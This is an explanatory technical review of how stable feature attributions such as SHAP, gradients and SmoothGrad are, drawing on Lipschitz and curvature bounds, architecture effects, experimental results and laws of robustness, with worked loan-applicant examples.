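Khan and colleagues trained a linear classifier, a support vector machine and ReLU networks with two and four layers on seven datasets. Three datasets were simulated, two were tabular (rice grains and telescope signals), and two contained images (MNIST and CIFAR-10). They estimated each classifier's probabilistic Lipschitzness, converted it into a minimum astuteness for each λ, and compared the area under the predicted astuteness curve with the area under the measured curve. Both areas range from 0 to 1.

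The measured area was always larger than the predicted area, as the theory requires. The gap ranged from 0.003, for CXPlain with a two-layer network on the simulated Switch data, to 0.761 (0.945 measured, 0.184 predicted), for SHAP with a support vector machine on the simulated Orange Skin data.

The predicted areas are poor numerical forecasts for SHAP. All the measured SHAP areas in the detailed results lie between 0.93 and 1.00, so always guessing 0.97 would be wrong by less than 0.04. The predictions are better at ordering the classifiers. In 29 of the 37 untied pairs of classifiers within the same dataset, the classifier with the higher predicted area also has the higher measured SHAP area. Four of the eight errors come from the rice data, where the support vector machine has the lowest prediction and the highest measured value. However, many of the measured differences are tiny, and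 some may be noise.

This prediction takes less computation than measuring the astuteness of SHAP directly on the trained model, because checking a pair of inputs requires two evaluations of the model instead of two runs of SHAP.

In another experiment, Khan and colleagues trained the same four-layer network with a strong limit, a weak limit or no limit on each layer's Lipschitz constant. With stronger limits, astuteness reached 1 at smaller values of λ for all three methods. The strong limit also reduced test accuracy from 97.6% to 80.9% on MNIST and from 49.7% to 32.8% on CIFAR-10, while the weak limit reduced it by less than one percentage point on either dataset. A smooth model also doesn't ensure that the scores are right. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) argues that SHAP can mislead even for Lipschitz-continuous regression models.

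### Smoothness on inputs that never occur

The proof assumes that the model is smooth on inputs with features removed, which may not resemble any real applicant. Suppose that income and credit score are always nearly equal, with values between 1 and 3. The model returns 0.5 for every real applicant, but when the credit score is set to zero, its output jumps from 0 to 1 as income passes 2. SHAP averages over the two orders in which the features can be added, and one of them includes this jump. If an applicant's income rises from 1.99 to 2.01, the attribution to income rises by 0.5 and the attribution to credit score falls by 0.5, although the prediction has not changed and α is zero.

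For this reason, the SHAP theorem guarantees an astuteness of at least 1 − β instead of 1 − α, where β covers the masked inputs. Khan and colleagues show in a lemma that β approaches α when exact zeros are rare in the data, but they do not estimate β in their experiments. The lemma also does not cover the example above. It counts a masked input as a violation if the original input violated the smoothness condition, and in that example, no original input does. Engineers can test the trained model's smoothness directly on masked pairs instead of relying on the lemma.

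The problem also affects methods that remove a single feature. The proof for these methods assumes that removing the feature makes the change in output smaller, which is false in this example.

### The role of the feature-removal distribution

*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) avoids the masked-input problem by assuming that L holds for every possible input. When removed features are replaced with a fixed baseline, or with values drawn independently of the revealed features, the paper obtains the same Euclidean constants as Khan and colleagues, 2√d L for SHAP and √d L for RISE.

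Conditional SHAP needs an additional term. When an applicant's income changes, so does the distribution from which the method fills in the credit score. Lin and colleagues replace L with L + 2BM, where B is the largest absolute output and M limits how fast this distribution can change. For Gaussian features with covariance matrix Σ, they give

M = ½ √(λ_max(Σ⁻¹) − λ_min(Σ⁻¹)),

where λ_max and λ_min are the largest and smallest eigenvalues. The lender can calculate M from the dataset before training.

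This formula overstates the harm from correlation. If income and credit score are Gaussian with correlation ρ, a change in income shifts the expected credit score by ρ times as much and leaves its spread unchanged. The filled-in input therefore moves at most √(1 + ρ²) times as far as the revealed features, so L√(1 + ρ²) is enough. The table compares the resulting limits for 23 standardized features, with L = 0.5, B = 1 and one correlated pair.

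| Correlation ρ | Limit from L + 2BM | Limit from the Gaussian shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 15.9 | 5.4 |
| 0.9 | 34.3 | 6.5 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 6.7 |

In simulations with a logistic regression and four features, Lin and colleagues found that the largest changes in conditional SHAP scores grew with the correlation ρ but stayed finite at ρ = 1, where M is infinite. They attribute this gap to a loose inequality in the derivation of M.

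They also limit how much attributions can change when the model changes. For SHAP with a baseline or independent sampling, the change is at most 2√d times the largest difference between the two models' outputs on any input, where d is the number of features. In the loan example with five features, the scores moved by 0.085 after retraining. If these are SHAP scores of this kind, the two models' outputs must differ by at least 0.085/(2√5) = 0.019 on some input, even though both models gave this applicant the same probability.

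Conditional removal gives SHAP a weaker guarantee against changes in the input but a stronger one against changes in the model. The guarantee for model changes is stronger because only differences between the models on realistic inputs count. Lin and colleagues tested two logistic regressions, with coefficients (5, 0, 3, 1) and (0, 5, 3, 1), on data whose first two features were identical, so the two models made the same predictions. Their conditional SHAP scores were almost the same, while their scores from other versions of SHAP could differ greatly.

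### SmoothGrad and continuous LIME

Users can adjust the stability of two other methods, SmoothGrad and Continuous LIME, by choosing the standard deviation σ of a normal distribution centered on the input. SmoothGrad averages the model's gradient over random points drawn from this distribution. Continuous LIME fits an unweighted linear model to the outputs at such points, without binning or regularization. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* proves that both methods give the same attribution on average, and that this average is Lipschitz with a constant proportional to the model's largest gradient divided by σ. The constant does not depend on the number of features.

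The paper gives the constant as L/(2σ), where L is the largest gradient norm. This is too small, since for f(x) = L|x| the averaged gradient changes at a rate of about 0.8L/σ at zero. The proof appears to be missing a factor of 2, and restoring it gives L/σ. Doubling σ still halves the limit. For L = 0.5 and σ = 1, the limit is 0.5, which is not comparable with SHAP's 4.8 because these attributions are slopes, while SHAP's are shares of a prediction.

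The guarantee applies to the average over infinitely many samples. In tests on a simulated dataset and on data about company bankruptcies and online shopping, the differences between the attributions for neighbouring inputs approached zero as the number of samples grew. SmoothGrad levelled off after about 200 samples, sooner than continuous LIME.

The stability of an unaveraged gradient depends on curvature instead of L. For a variant of Integrated Gradients, *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) derives a bound that involves both L and the Lipschitz constant of the gradient.

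### What the architecture determines about L

A linear layer can multiply the distance between two inputs by at most its spectral norm, the largest singular value of its weight matrix. ReLU never increases distances, so the product of the layers' spectral norms is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network. Ten layers with a norm of 1.5 give a bound of about 58, while ten layers with a norm of 1 give a bound of 1. The exact constant for a logistic regression is the length of the coefficient vector divided by 4, because the sigmoid function has a maximum slope of 1/4.

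Depth and width alone set no upper limit on L, since training can make the weights arbitrarily large. To guarantee a limit before training, engineers have to restrict the norms of the weights. For example, three ReLU layers with norms of at most 1, followed by a sigmoid, have L ≤ 0.25. With 23 features, the SHAP limit is then 2.4, whatever the network learns. Weight decay, an ordinary training setting, can also restrict the norms. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) explains that with the optimizer Muon, whose updates have a bounded norm, a weight decay of w keeps each layer's spectral norm at or below 1/w.

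With other optimizers, weight decay usually only encourages smaller norms. Lin and colleagues trained networks on wine-quality data and three image datasets and found that more weight decay made SHAP scores change less under random input perturbations. Accuracy barely changed on three of the datasets, but strong weight decay reduced it on the fourth, Imagenette.

An upper bound on L can be far larger than L itself, and computing L exactly is hard for large networks. Newhouse and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-10 that both reached about 45% accuracy, but their upper bounds on L were 15.2 and 7,618.8. A large bound may therefore reflect the training method more than the difficulty of the task.

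Transformers, which most language models use, present a further difficulty. Their self-attention layers replace each token's vector with a weighted average over all tokens, and the weights depend on dot products between tokens. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that standard dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if inputs are unbounded. Suppose each token is a single number, one token is 0, and the others are split evenly between t and −t. The zero token weights all tokens equally, so its output is 0. Moving it to a small value ε shifts weight towards the tokens at t, and the output becomes about aεt², where a is a learned weight. The output therefore changes about at² times as fast as the input, and this ratio grows without limit as t increases.

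Dot-product attention has a finite Lipschitz constant if all tokens lie within a ball of radius R. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) describes this restriction as harmless in practice because real inputs are bounded. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) shows that, for a given R, the constant grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of tokens. With 100 tokens and weight norms of 1, its formula gives an upper bound of about 39 for R = 1 and about 3,500 for R = 10. Two reviews from 2026, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* and *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, still give only local bounds of this kind for dot-product attention.

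*Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues, 2025) derives a local limit that also depends on how a token distributes its attention. One factor in this limit peaks at 0.5 when attention is split equally between two tokens, and falls to 0.02 when one of them receives 99%. On a trained vision transformer, the paper's estimate of this factor had an average error of 3.5%, compared with 85% for an earlier estimate. But calculating the limit requires the trained weights and a specific input, so it cannot help a lender choose an architecture before training.

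Newhouse and colleagues modified self-attention to make it Lipschitz and limited the weight norms throughout training. A transformer with 145 million parameters and a Lipschitz bound below 10 predicted 21% of tokens in internet text correctly. To match the 39.4% of an unconstrained model, they had to raise the bound to 10²⁶⁴, which is too large to give a useful guarantee for any attribution method. The network seems far smoother than this bound guarantees. Its largest internal activation on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 in the unconstrained model.

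## How depth, weights and activation functions limit changes in gradient attributions

A small Lipschitz constant limits how fast SHAP scores can change, but it limits changes in gradient attributions much less. If a model has Lipschitz constant L, none of its gradients is longer than L, so two gradients differ by at most 2L. However, they can differ by that much at almost identical inputs, as the gradients of sin(100x)/100 do.

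In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) made barely visible changes to a photograph of a dog so that its attribution map on VGG-16, a trained image classifier, matched that of a cat photograph. They ran the attack on 100 images for each of six attribution methods. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the outputs was about 0.001. They explain this by the curvature of the surface formed by all inputs with the same output. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, so it can turn quickly only where the surface is strongly curved.

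### From the Hessian to a limit on the gradient

Suppose an applicant's features change from x to x + δ. Adding up the changes in the gradient along the straight line between the two inputs gives

∇f(x + δ) − ∇f(x) = ∫₀¹ H(x + tδ) δ dt.

If the norm of the Hessian H never exceeds H*, changing the input by δ changes the gradient by at most H*‖δ‖. In *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) derive this limit for any path between the two inputs, replacing ‖δ‖ with the path's length. The limit is smallest for a straight line because it is the shortest path.

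A lender that reports the top feature also needs to know the gap between the scores. Suppose the partial derivative for income is 0.05 larger than the one for credit score. The gap shrinks by at most √2 H* per unit of input change, so income stays ahead for any change smaller than 0.05/(√2 H*). With H* = 1, this is 0.035 standard deviations, or about $700 of income if one standard deviation is $20,000. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, conclude from a similar bound that a small Hessian alone does not guarantee a stable ranking. In their example with tabular data, the perturbed attribution closer to the original kept only two of its top three features, while a more distant one kept all three. Their training method therefore both reduces the Hessian and widens the gaps between the top features and the rest.

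### How weights and depth enter the bound

The effect of depth is already visible in a network with one neuron in each of two layers, f(x) = σ(w₂σ(w₁x)), where σ is the activation function. With z₁ = w₁x and z₂ = w₂σ(z₁), its derivatives are

f′ = σ′(z₂) w₂ σ′(z₁) w₁

f″ = σ″(z₂) (w₂ σ′(z₁) w₁)² + σ′(z₂) w₂ σ″(z₁) w₁².

The second derivative has one term per layer, because the product rule differentiates each layer's slope in turn. In each term, the weights up to that layer appear squared, because they carry a change in the input to the layer and are also part of the gradient. The weights above the layer appear only once.

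The theorem of Dombrowski and colleagues extends this to fully connected networks with L layers. If the slope of the activation function is at most 1 and its second derivative is at most s, then

‖H‖ ≤ s Σₘ ‖W₁‖² … ‖Wₘ‖² · ‖Wₘ₊₁‖ … ‖W_L‖,

where m runs from 1 to L and ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. ReLU has no second derivative at zero, so the theorem needs a smooth activation function such as softplus, log(1 + e^(βz))/β. Softplus approaches ReLU as β grows. Its slope is at most 1 and its second derivative at most β/4. If all layers have the same norm w, the bound becomes

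‖H‖ ≤ (β/4) w^L (w + w² + … + w^L).

For β = 10 it has these values:

| Norm of each layer | Three layers | Six layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 15 |
| 2 | 280 | 20,160 |
| 32 | 2.8 × 10⁹ | 3.0 × 10¹⁸ |

Adding layers raises the bound steeply when the norms exceed 1 but lowers it when they are well below 1, so we cannot predict the direction of the effect from the number of layers alone.

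A norm of 32 is realistic. He initialization, a standard way to choose starting weights, draws each weight with variance 2/n for a layer with n inputs. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 weights with variance 1/256, so its squared norm is about 1,024. The resulting bound of 3 × 10¹⁸ for six layers is vacuous. No gradient of this network can be longer than the product of the norms, 32⁶ or about 10⁹, so two gradients differ by at most about 2 × 10⁹. The Hessian bound improves on this only for input changes below 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, which for income is about a thousandth of a cent. (The theorem concerns a single output. Counting only the last-layer weights that feed this output reduces the bound to about 10¹⁶, which is still vacuous.)

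Much of the excess comes from the Frobenius norm, which counts every direction in which a layer can stretch its input. A single input change can grow by at most the spectral norm, which is about 2.8 for such a matrix. The same derivation with spectral norms gives a bound of about 10⁶. *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (2024) describes such products of layer norms as conservative, particularly for deep networks. Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, combine each layer's Lipschitz constant and curvature step by step, and their method also covers networks with skip connections. Like the other bounds, it requires the trained weights unless engineers restrict the norms in advance. For example, three softplus layers with β = 10 and spectral norms of at most 1 have a Hessian norm of at most 7.5, whatever their trained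 weights.

Dombrowski and colleagues bound how much the gradient of a ReLU network can change along a path on which the output stays constant. If the path crosses K kinks, the gradient changes by at most √K times the product of the norms of the layers' weights. But no gradient is longer than this product, so any two gradients differ by at most twice the product, and the theorem adds nothing when K is four or more.

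### Tests on CIFAR-10

To test the predicted effects, Dombrowski and colleagues trained 145 versions of an image classifier with four convolutional and two fully connected layers, varying the weight decay, the activation function and a penalty on the Hessian. They added Gaussian noise to all 10,000 test images and measured the Pearson correlation between the gradient attributions before and after. In the table, the noise has a standard deviation of 2.5% of the input range.

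| Network | Test accuracy | Correlation | Average Hessian norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no weight decay | 85.8% | 0.32 | undefined |
| ReLU, weight decay 0.0005 | 88.6% | 0.45 | undefined |
| ReLU, weight decay 0.005 | 86.1% | 0.62 | undefined |
| Softplus β = 10, weight decay 0.0005 | 88.8% | 0.49 | 92 |
| Softplus β = 1, weight decay 0.0005 | 86.8% | 0.63 | 28 |
| Softplus β = 10, weight decay 0.0005, Hessian penalty 10⁻⁶ | 88.2% | 0.73 | 18 |
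| Softplus β = 10, weight decay 0.0005, Hessian penalty 10⁻⁴ | 86.5% | 0.88 | 3 |

Weight decay, smoother activations and the Hessian penalty all made gradients more stable, as the theory predicts. Moderate weight decay also improved accuracy, but doubling it from 0.005 to 0.01 reduced the ReLU network's accuracy to 81.4% and barely improved the correlation. The Hessian penalty gave the most stability for a given loss of accuracy. Computing the whole Hessian would take one backward pass per pixel, so the penalty uses the identity ‖H‖² = E‖Hv‖², where v is a vector with independent standard normal entries. A single random v estimated the Hessian norm with an error of about 6%.

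The correlations may make the attributions look more stable than they are. Before comparing two attributions, Dombrowski and colleagues summed the absolute values over the colour channels, so a score that changed only its sign did not lower the correlation. Softplus and the Hessian penalty helped less when the noise turned a few pixels completely black or white, which is plausible because the Hessian at an image describes only the effect of small changes to it.

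The bound is far larger than the measured Hessian norms. For the softplus network with β = 10 and no weight decay, the average layer norm was 30 and the average Hessian norm was 504. For six fully connected layers with norm 30, the bound is about 1.4 × 10¹⁸. This comparison is rough, since most of the network's layers are convolutional and their norms differ, but the gap is 15 orders of magnitude. The bound also overstates the effect of weight decay. When weight decay reduced the average layer norm from 30 to 3.5, the Hessian norm fell roughly with the square of the layer norm, while the bound depends on its twelfth power. The bound predicted the effect of β better. Without weight decay, reducing β from 10 to 1 divided the Hessian norm by 8.5, close to the predicted 10, although with weight decay of 0.0005 it divided the norm by only 3.2.

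A network with a much larger bound can even have more stable gradients. A softplus network with weight decay of 0.005 had an average layer norm of 4.8. Another, with no weight decay but a Hessian penalty of 10⁻⁵, had an average layer norm of 20.6, so its bound is about 30 million times larger. Yet its gradients were more stable, with a correlation of 0.84 compared with 0.64 for the first network. The two networks were almost equally accurate.

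### Curvature relative to the gradient

The measured Hessian norms of these two networks, 9.5 and 8.5, do not explain the difference in stability either, probably because weight decay shrinks the gradient along with the Hessian. If both halve, the gradient changes half as much in absolute terms but just as much relative to its length, and correlation measures relative change.

*Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2022) therefore divides the Hessian norm by the length of the gradient to get a relative curvature. To a first approximation, an input change of length r changes the gradient by at most r times the relative curvature, as a fraction of the gradient's length. Srinivas and colleagues tested this on ResNet-18, an image classifier with skip connections, using the gradients of its loss on CIFAR-100. A version with nearly ReLU activations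 had a relative curvature of 271, and a softplus version with weight decay had 70, both with an accuracy of 77.4%. Their own design with a gradient penalty reduced the relative curvature to 25 and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. Noise of length 0.001 should therefore change the gradient by up to about 27% in the nearly ReLU network and 2.5% in the smoothest one. The measured changes followed the predicted trend closely, and the low-curvature networks were about ten times more stable.

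Relative curvature also simplifies the role of depth, because the layers above each layer cancel out. For a chain of one-dimensional functions, multiply each layer's relative curvature by the slopes of all the layers below it, and the sum of these products is the most the chain's relative curvature can be. With softplus, each activation contributes at most β, so a chain with weights of 2 and β = 10 has a relative curvature of at most 140 with three layers and 1,260 with six.

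This argument does not fully apply to wider networks, because the slopes of several neurons can cancel. The function softplus(x) + softplus(−x) has slope 0 at x = 0 but a second derivative of β/2, so its relative curvature grows without bound as x approaches 0. Srinivas and colleagues give a general version that multiplies each layer's term by the layer's width, but they appear to overlook such cancellation.

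Engineers who measure curvature after training should use held-out data. In these experiments, the gradient and Hessian norms of the loss were more than ten times larger on test images than on training images, while the relative curvature of the standard network differed by only 2.5% between the two sets. The norms were probably smaller on training images because the network fitted those images almost perfectly, which leaves the loss nearly flat around them.

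### The activation function is not a guarantee

Choosing a small β before training does not by itself restrict what a network can learn. Dombrowski and colleagues show that a softplus network with β = 1 can compute exactly the same function as one with β = 10. Its first-layer weights and hidden biases must be ten times larger and its last-layer weights ten times smaller. In their experiments, training did not produce such rescaled weights, and the layer norms stayed similar for all values of β. The benefit of a smooth activation therefore depends on how training behaves, unless engineers also limit the weight norms. (Weight decay and softplus can also affect retraining stability, but this requires a separate argument.)

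The smoothest activation may not make predictions the most robust to attack. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that classifiers best resisted attacks on their predictions when the activation's second derivative peaked between 4 and 10. For softplus, this means β between 16 and 40. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, however, gradient attributions were still becoming more stable as β fell to 0.5.

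If retraining is not an option, engineers can smooth only the explanation. In their 2019 paper, Dombrowski and colleagues kept the ReLU network for predictions but computed attributions from a copy with softplus activations and β around 1. For a single ReLU neuron, they prove that the softplus gradient equals the ReLU gradient averaged over a certain kind of random noise, similar to what SmoothGrad computes. The softplus method takes one backward pass, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50. However, the resulting attributions describe a smoother function than the one used for predictions.

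### Attributions other than the gradient

Lower curvature also stabilized other attribution methods. Dombrowski and colleagues compared the ReLU network without weight decay and the softplus network with weight decay of 0.0005 and a Hessian penalty of 10⁻⁶. The correlation rose from 0.53 to 0.82 for Integrated Gradients and from 0.91 to 0.98 for layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes scores backwards through the network by its own rules. Layer-wise relevance propagation was more stable on the ReLU network than gradients were on the softplus network.

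*Feature Attribution from First Principles* proves a general link to the Hessian. It considers attributions that are complete with respect to a baseline x′, give a score of zero to features that never affect the output, and are linear, meaning that the scores for a sum of models are the sums of their scores. Approximate the model near x by a linear function plus a remainder. The first two conditions fix the attribution of each linear term, so

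φ(x, f) = ∇f(x) ⊙ (x − x′) + φ(x, R),

where ⊙ multiplies the vectors feature by feature and R is the remainder. For a linear model the remainder is zero, so every such attribution equals the gradient times the input's difference from the baseline.

If all features lie between 0 and 1 and the Hessian norm is at most M, the remainder R is at most dM/2. The attribution of R then has length at most K·dM/2, where K limits how fast the attribution can change with the model's output. For SHAP with a fixed baseline, Lin and colleagues' result on model changes gives K = 2√d, so the limit is d√d M, or 110M for 23 features. When the output is a probability, a vector of 23 SHAP scores has length at most √23 ≈ 4.8. The limit is therefore informative only if M is below 1/23, which requires an almost linear model.

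Integrated Gradients has no finite K. The function sin(n(x₁ − x₂))/n becomes arbitrarily small as n grows, but its gradient on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) is always (1, −1), so its attribution at (1, 1) has length √2 for every n. However, because the method averages gradients along a line, the remainder, which is the difference between the attribution and the gradient times the input difference, is at most M√d/2, or about 2.4M for 23 features.

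Low curvature makes such attributions behave like those of a linear model, but attributions can be stable without it. For example, the function sin(100x)/100 has high curvature, but its complete attribution is nearly constant.

### What skip connections determine before training

At the start of training, the weights are random with a known distribution, so one can predict from the architecture alone how similar the gradients at two inputs will be. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues did this for ReLU networks in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) and found that the gradients of deep networks without skip connections resemble random noise.

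The calculation counts paths through the network. A gradient is a sum over all paths of active neurons, and each path contributes the product of its weights. Different paths are uncorrelated, because the weights are independent with mean zero. Suppose each layer has N neurons, and each input activates half of them. One input then has (N/2)^L active paths, each with variance (2/N)^L under He initialization, so its gradient has variance 1. If both inputs activate the same quarter of the neurons in each layer, they share (N/4)^L paths, and the correlation between their gradients is

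(N/4)^L × (2/N)^L = 1/2^L.

A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output, so every path can bypass the layer. Each layer now multiplies the variance by 1 + 1 = 2 and the covariance by 1 + 1/2 = 3/2, so the correlation after L layers is (3/4)^L.

| Layers | No skip connections | Skip connections |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.056 |
| 24 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.001 |
| 50 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |

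Skip connections alone therefore only slow the exponential decay of the correlation. Adding batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's values over a batch of examples, helps much more. The correlation then falls in proportion to 1/√L, where L is the number of layers. For 100 layers, Balduzzi and colleagues predict a correlation of 0.1, or 0.7 if the network also multiplies each layer's contribution by 0.1. In a related architecture, the correlation stays near 0.61 at any depth, but each layer contributes almost nothing. The difference between architectures depends on nonlinearity, because linear networks do not shatter gradients at all, as *Skip Connections Eliminate Singularities* (2017) points out.

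These rates apply to typical pairs of inputs, while input stability concerns nearby ones. If a small change to an applicant leaves 99% of the active neurons in every layer active, the same calculation gives a correlation of 0.99^L without skip connections. This is 0.90 for 10 layers and 0.61 for 50, a much slower decay than in the table. The assumption that a quarter of the neurons are active for both inputs also holds on average only with batch normalization. Balduzzi and colleagues found that without it, this proportion rises with depth.

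Their experiments still show an effect at short distances. They computed the gradients of random networks with a single input feature at 256 evenly spaced points between −2 and 2. Neighbouring gradients were similar with one hidden layer but looked like white noise with 24 layers. A 50-layer network with skip connections and batch normalization was in between. Convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 images showed the same pattern.

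It is unclear whether the difference survives training. Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training and call its effect on training an open problem. They also describe initial weights that make a ReLU-based network exactly linear, so its gradients are identical at every input until training makes it nonlinear. Very deep networks that started with these weights and had no skip connections reached about the same accuracy on CIFAR-10 as networks with skip connections. The correlation between gradients before training therefore depends on the initial weights as well as the architecture, and training can change it greatly.

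Skip connections do not guarantee stable gradients after training. The ResNet-18 with the relative curvature of 271 had both skip connections and batch normalization. In 2019, Dombrowski and colleagues got comparable results when they repeated their attack on ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, which have skip connections, and on AlexNet, which has none. But the attack used deliberately chosen perturbations, so skip connections may still reduce the effect of ordinary noise on a trained network.

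## What sample size, input dimension and parameter count imply

The limits on SHAP scores and gradients depend on properties of the trained model, such as its Lipschitz constant or its layer norms, and the size of a network does not determine these. One well-known result uses three counts that engineers have before training: the number of training rows n, the number of input features d and the number of parameters p. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that a model that fits noisy training data too closely has a Lipschitz constant L of at least order

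√(nd/p).

To make "too closely" precise, suppose that the labels lie between −1 and 1 and contain noise with variance σ². Even the best possible predictor then has a mean squared error of σ² on new data. The law applies to any model whose training error is at most σ² − ε, for some positive ε, because such a model has fitted part of the noise. The full formula multiplies √(nd/p) by ε/σ and divides the result by a constant and a logarithmic factor.

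For example, with a dataset of 10,000 rows and 100 features, about 10,000 parameters can be enough to fit every label, since n equations generally need n unknowns. But under the law, such a model has a Lipschitz constant of order 10 or more. Reducing this lower bound to order 1 takes nd parameters, or one million.

The law covers almost any kind of model with parameters of moderate magnitude, including deep networks. A weight that a convolutional network uses in many places counts once. In a sparse network, only the nonzero weights count, apart from a logarithmic factor, so removing 90% of a network's weights raises the floor by a factor of about √10 ≈ 3.2. The law also applies to a small network trained to imitate a large one. Bubeck and Sellke show that depth has almost no advantage over width unless the product of the layers' spectral norms is extremely large, although the basic version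 of the floor for a network with D layers, √(nd/(Dp)), falls as D increases.

### Why smooth functions rarely fit random labels

The proof needs an assumption about the inputs, called isoperimetry. It requires every function with Lipschitz constant L to stay close to its mean on most inputs:

P(|f(x) − E[f]| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−dt²/(2cL²)),

where c is a constant. Gaussian inputs satisfy this with c of order 1 if their typical length is 1, and so do inputs spread evenly over a sphere. With 3,072 features and c = 1, a function with L = 10 differs from its mean by 1 or more on at most 4 in 10 million inputs. With L = 55, the inequality no longer excludes anything.

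Suppose f is a fixed function and each training row gets a label of −1 or 1 by coin toss. To fit the labels, f has to equal −1 on about half of the rows and 1 on the rest. The mean of f is at least 1 away from one of these two values, so f takes that value on a random input with probability at most about exp(−d/L²), ignoring constants. About n/2 rows have that value as their label, so f fits all the labels with probability at most about exp(−nd/L²).

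A class of N functions has N chances to fit the labels, so the probability that at least one fits them is at most N exp(−nd/L²). This is tiny unless log N is at least nd/L². For a model with p parameters, log N is roughly p, because rounding each parameter to a limited number of values hardly changes the outputs. Fitting the labels therefore requires p ≥ nd/L², or equivalently L ≥ √(nd/p).

Real labels are only partly noise. Bubeck and Sellke show that, with high probability, the outputs of a model with training error below σ² − ε must correlate with the noise. The average product of output and noise over the training rows is at least ε/4. The same argument limits how many smooth functions can achieve this correlation.

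### The effective dimension, and data without isoperimetry

The number of columns in a dataset, d, can overstate its effective dimension. If an analyst copies every feature 100 times and divides each copy by 10, all distances between inputs stay the same, but d becomes 100 times larger. Isoperimetry then holds only with a constant c that is also 100 times larger, so the floor does not change. Neighbouring pixels are similar enough to raise the same problem.

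Bubeck and Sellke therefore hope that the law holds with a smaller effective dimension d, and they cite estimates of slightly more than 10 for MNIST and about 40 for the photographs in ImageNet. They compare the law with experiments by Madry and colleagues, who trained MNIST networks of different sizes to resist attacks. Accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. MNIST has n = 60,000 training images, so an effective dimension between 15 and 150 puts nd between 0.9 and 9 million. Using all 784 pixels gives 47 million. Bubeck and Sellke call this comparison highly speculative. The experiments measured accuracy under attack instead of Lipschitz constants, and the tenfold range for d makes it easier for the law to match the results.

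In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023) drop the isoperimetry assumption. They prove a lower bound of order √(n/p) on the network's Lipschitz constant for any distribution of inputs within a ball of radius 1. The bound has no factor of d because the inequality they use in place of isoperimetry has no d in its exponent.

This version adds little for large networks. When a network has more parameters than the dataset has rows, √(n/p) is below 1, but any model that outputs both −1 and 1 within the ball needs L ≥ 1 anyway, because no two inputs are more than 2 apart. Wu and colleagues suggest that a parameter count of order n may be enough for a smooth fit, and they point out that networks with a million parameters can fit CIFAR-10 robustly. But the original law also gives a million parameters if the effective dimension is 20 (50,000 × 20), so this observation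 does not favour either version. Wu and colleagues also present their floor as confirming an earlier conjecture about two-layer networks, which *Fundamental tradeoffs between memorization and robustness* (2021) discusses. Bubeck and Sellke state that conjecture with the factor d, so the √(n/p) floor is weaker than the conjecture.

Wu and colleagues prove a second lower bound, of order n^(1/d), that holds for any number of parameters. With more rows, the inputs lie closer together, so a model that fits their noise has to change its output over shorter distances. With 45,000 rows, n^(1/d) is 8.5 for 5 features, 1.6 for 23 features and almost exactly 1 for 3,072. The theorem multiplies these values by less than ε/768, which makes the bound too small to matter even for tables with few columns. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) derives the same order from the gap between training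 and test error under small attacks on the inputs.

### The extension to classifiers

The Lipschitz constant is a poor measure for classifiers. The predicted class jumps from one value to another, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. The score behind it can have one, but multiplying that score by 10 makes the constant ten times larger without changing any prediction. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) instead uses class stability, the average distance from an input to the nearest input that the model puts in a different class.

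Their law reverses the direction of the inequality, since high stability is now the goal. Suppose that a classifier's training error rate is at least ε below the lowest true error rate that any classifier of the same kind can reach. Its class stability is then at most of order

(1/ε) √(p/(nd)),

as long as d is large and p is at least n. As before, combining a close fit with high stability takes about nd parameters.

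This result applies to a finite set of possible classifiers, where p is the logarithm of their number. For networks with continuous weights, von Berg and colleagues instead limit normalized co-stability, which is the average absolute score divided by the score's Lipschitz constant. Normalized co-stability is never larger than class stability, because a score of 0.8 with a Lipschitz constant of 2, for example, cannot reach zero until the input has moved by 0.4. An upper limit on normalized co-stability therefore does not limit class stability. But computers store weights with finite precision, so any network in use belongs to a finite set.

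To test the predicted trend, von Berg and colleagues trained fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 until each network classified at least 99% of the training images correctly. The networks had four or eight hidden layers, with 128 to 2,048 neurons per layer. The researchers estimated the distance to the decision boundary by running an adversarial attack on each test image. On CIFAR-10, both measures rose with width and then levelled off, as did test accuracy, while standard weight norms followed a different pattern. Convolutional networks gave similar results for class stability. An attack can miss a closer boundary, so the estimates may be too high for some images. The theory leaves its constant unspecified, so these experiments can test the trend but not the size of the limit.

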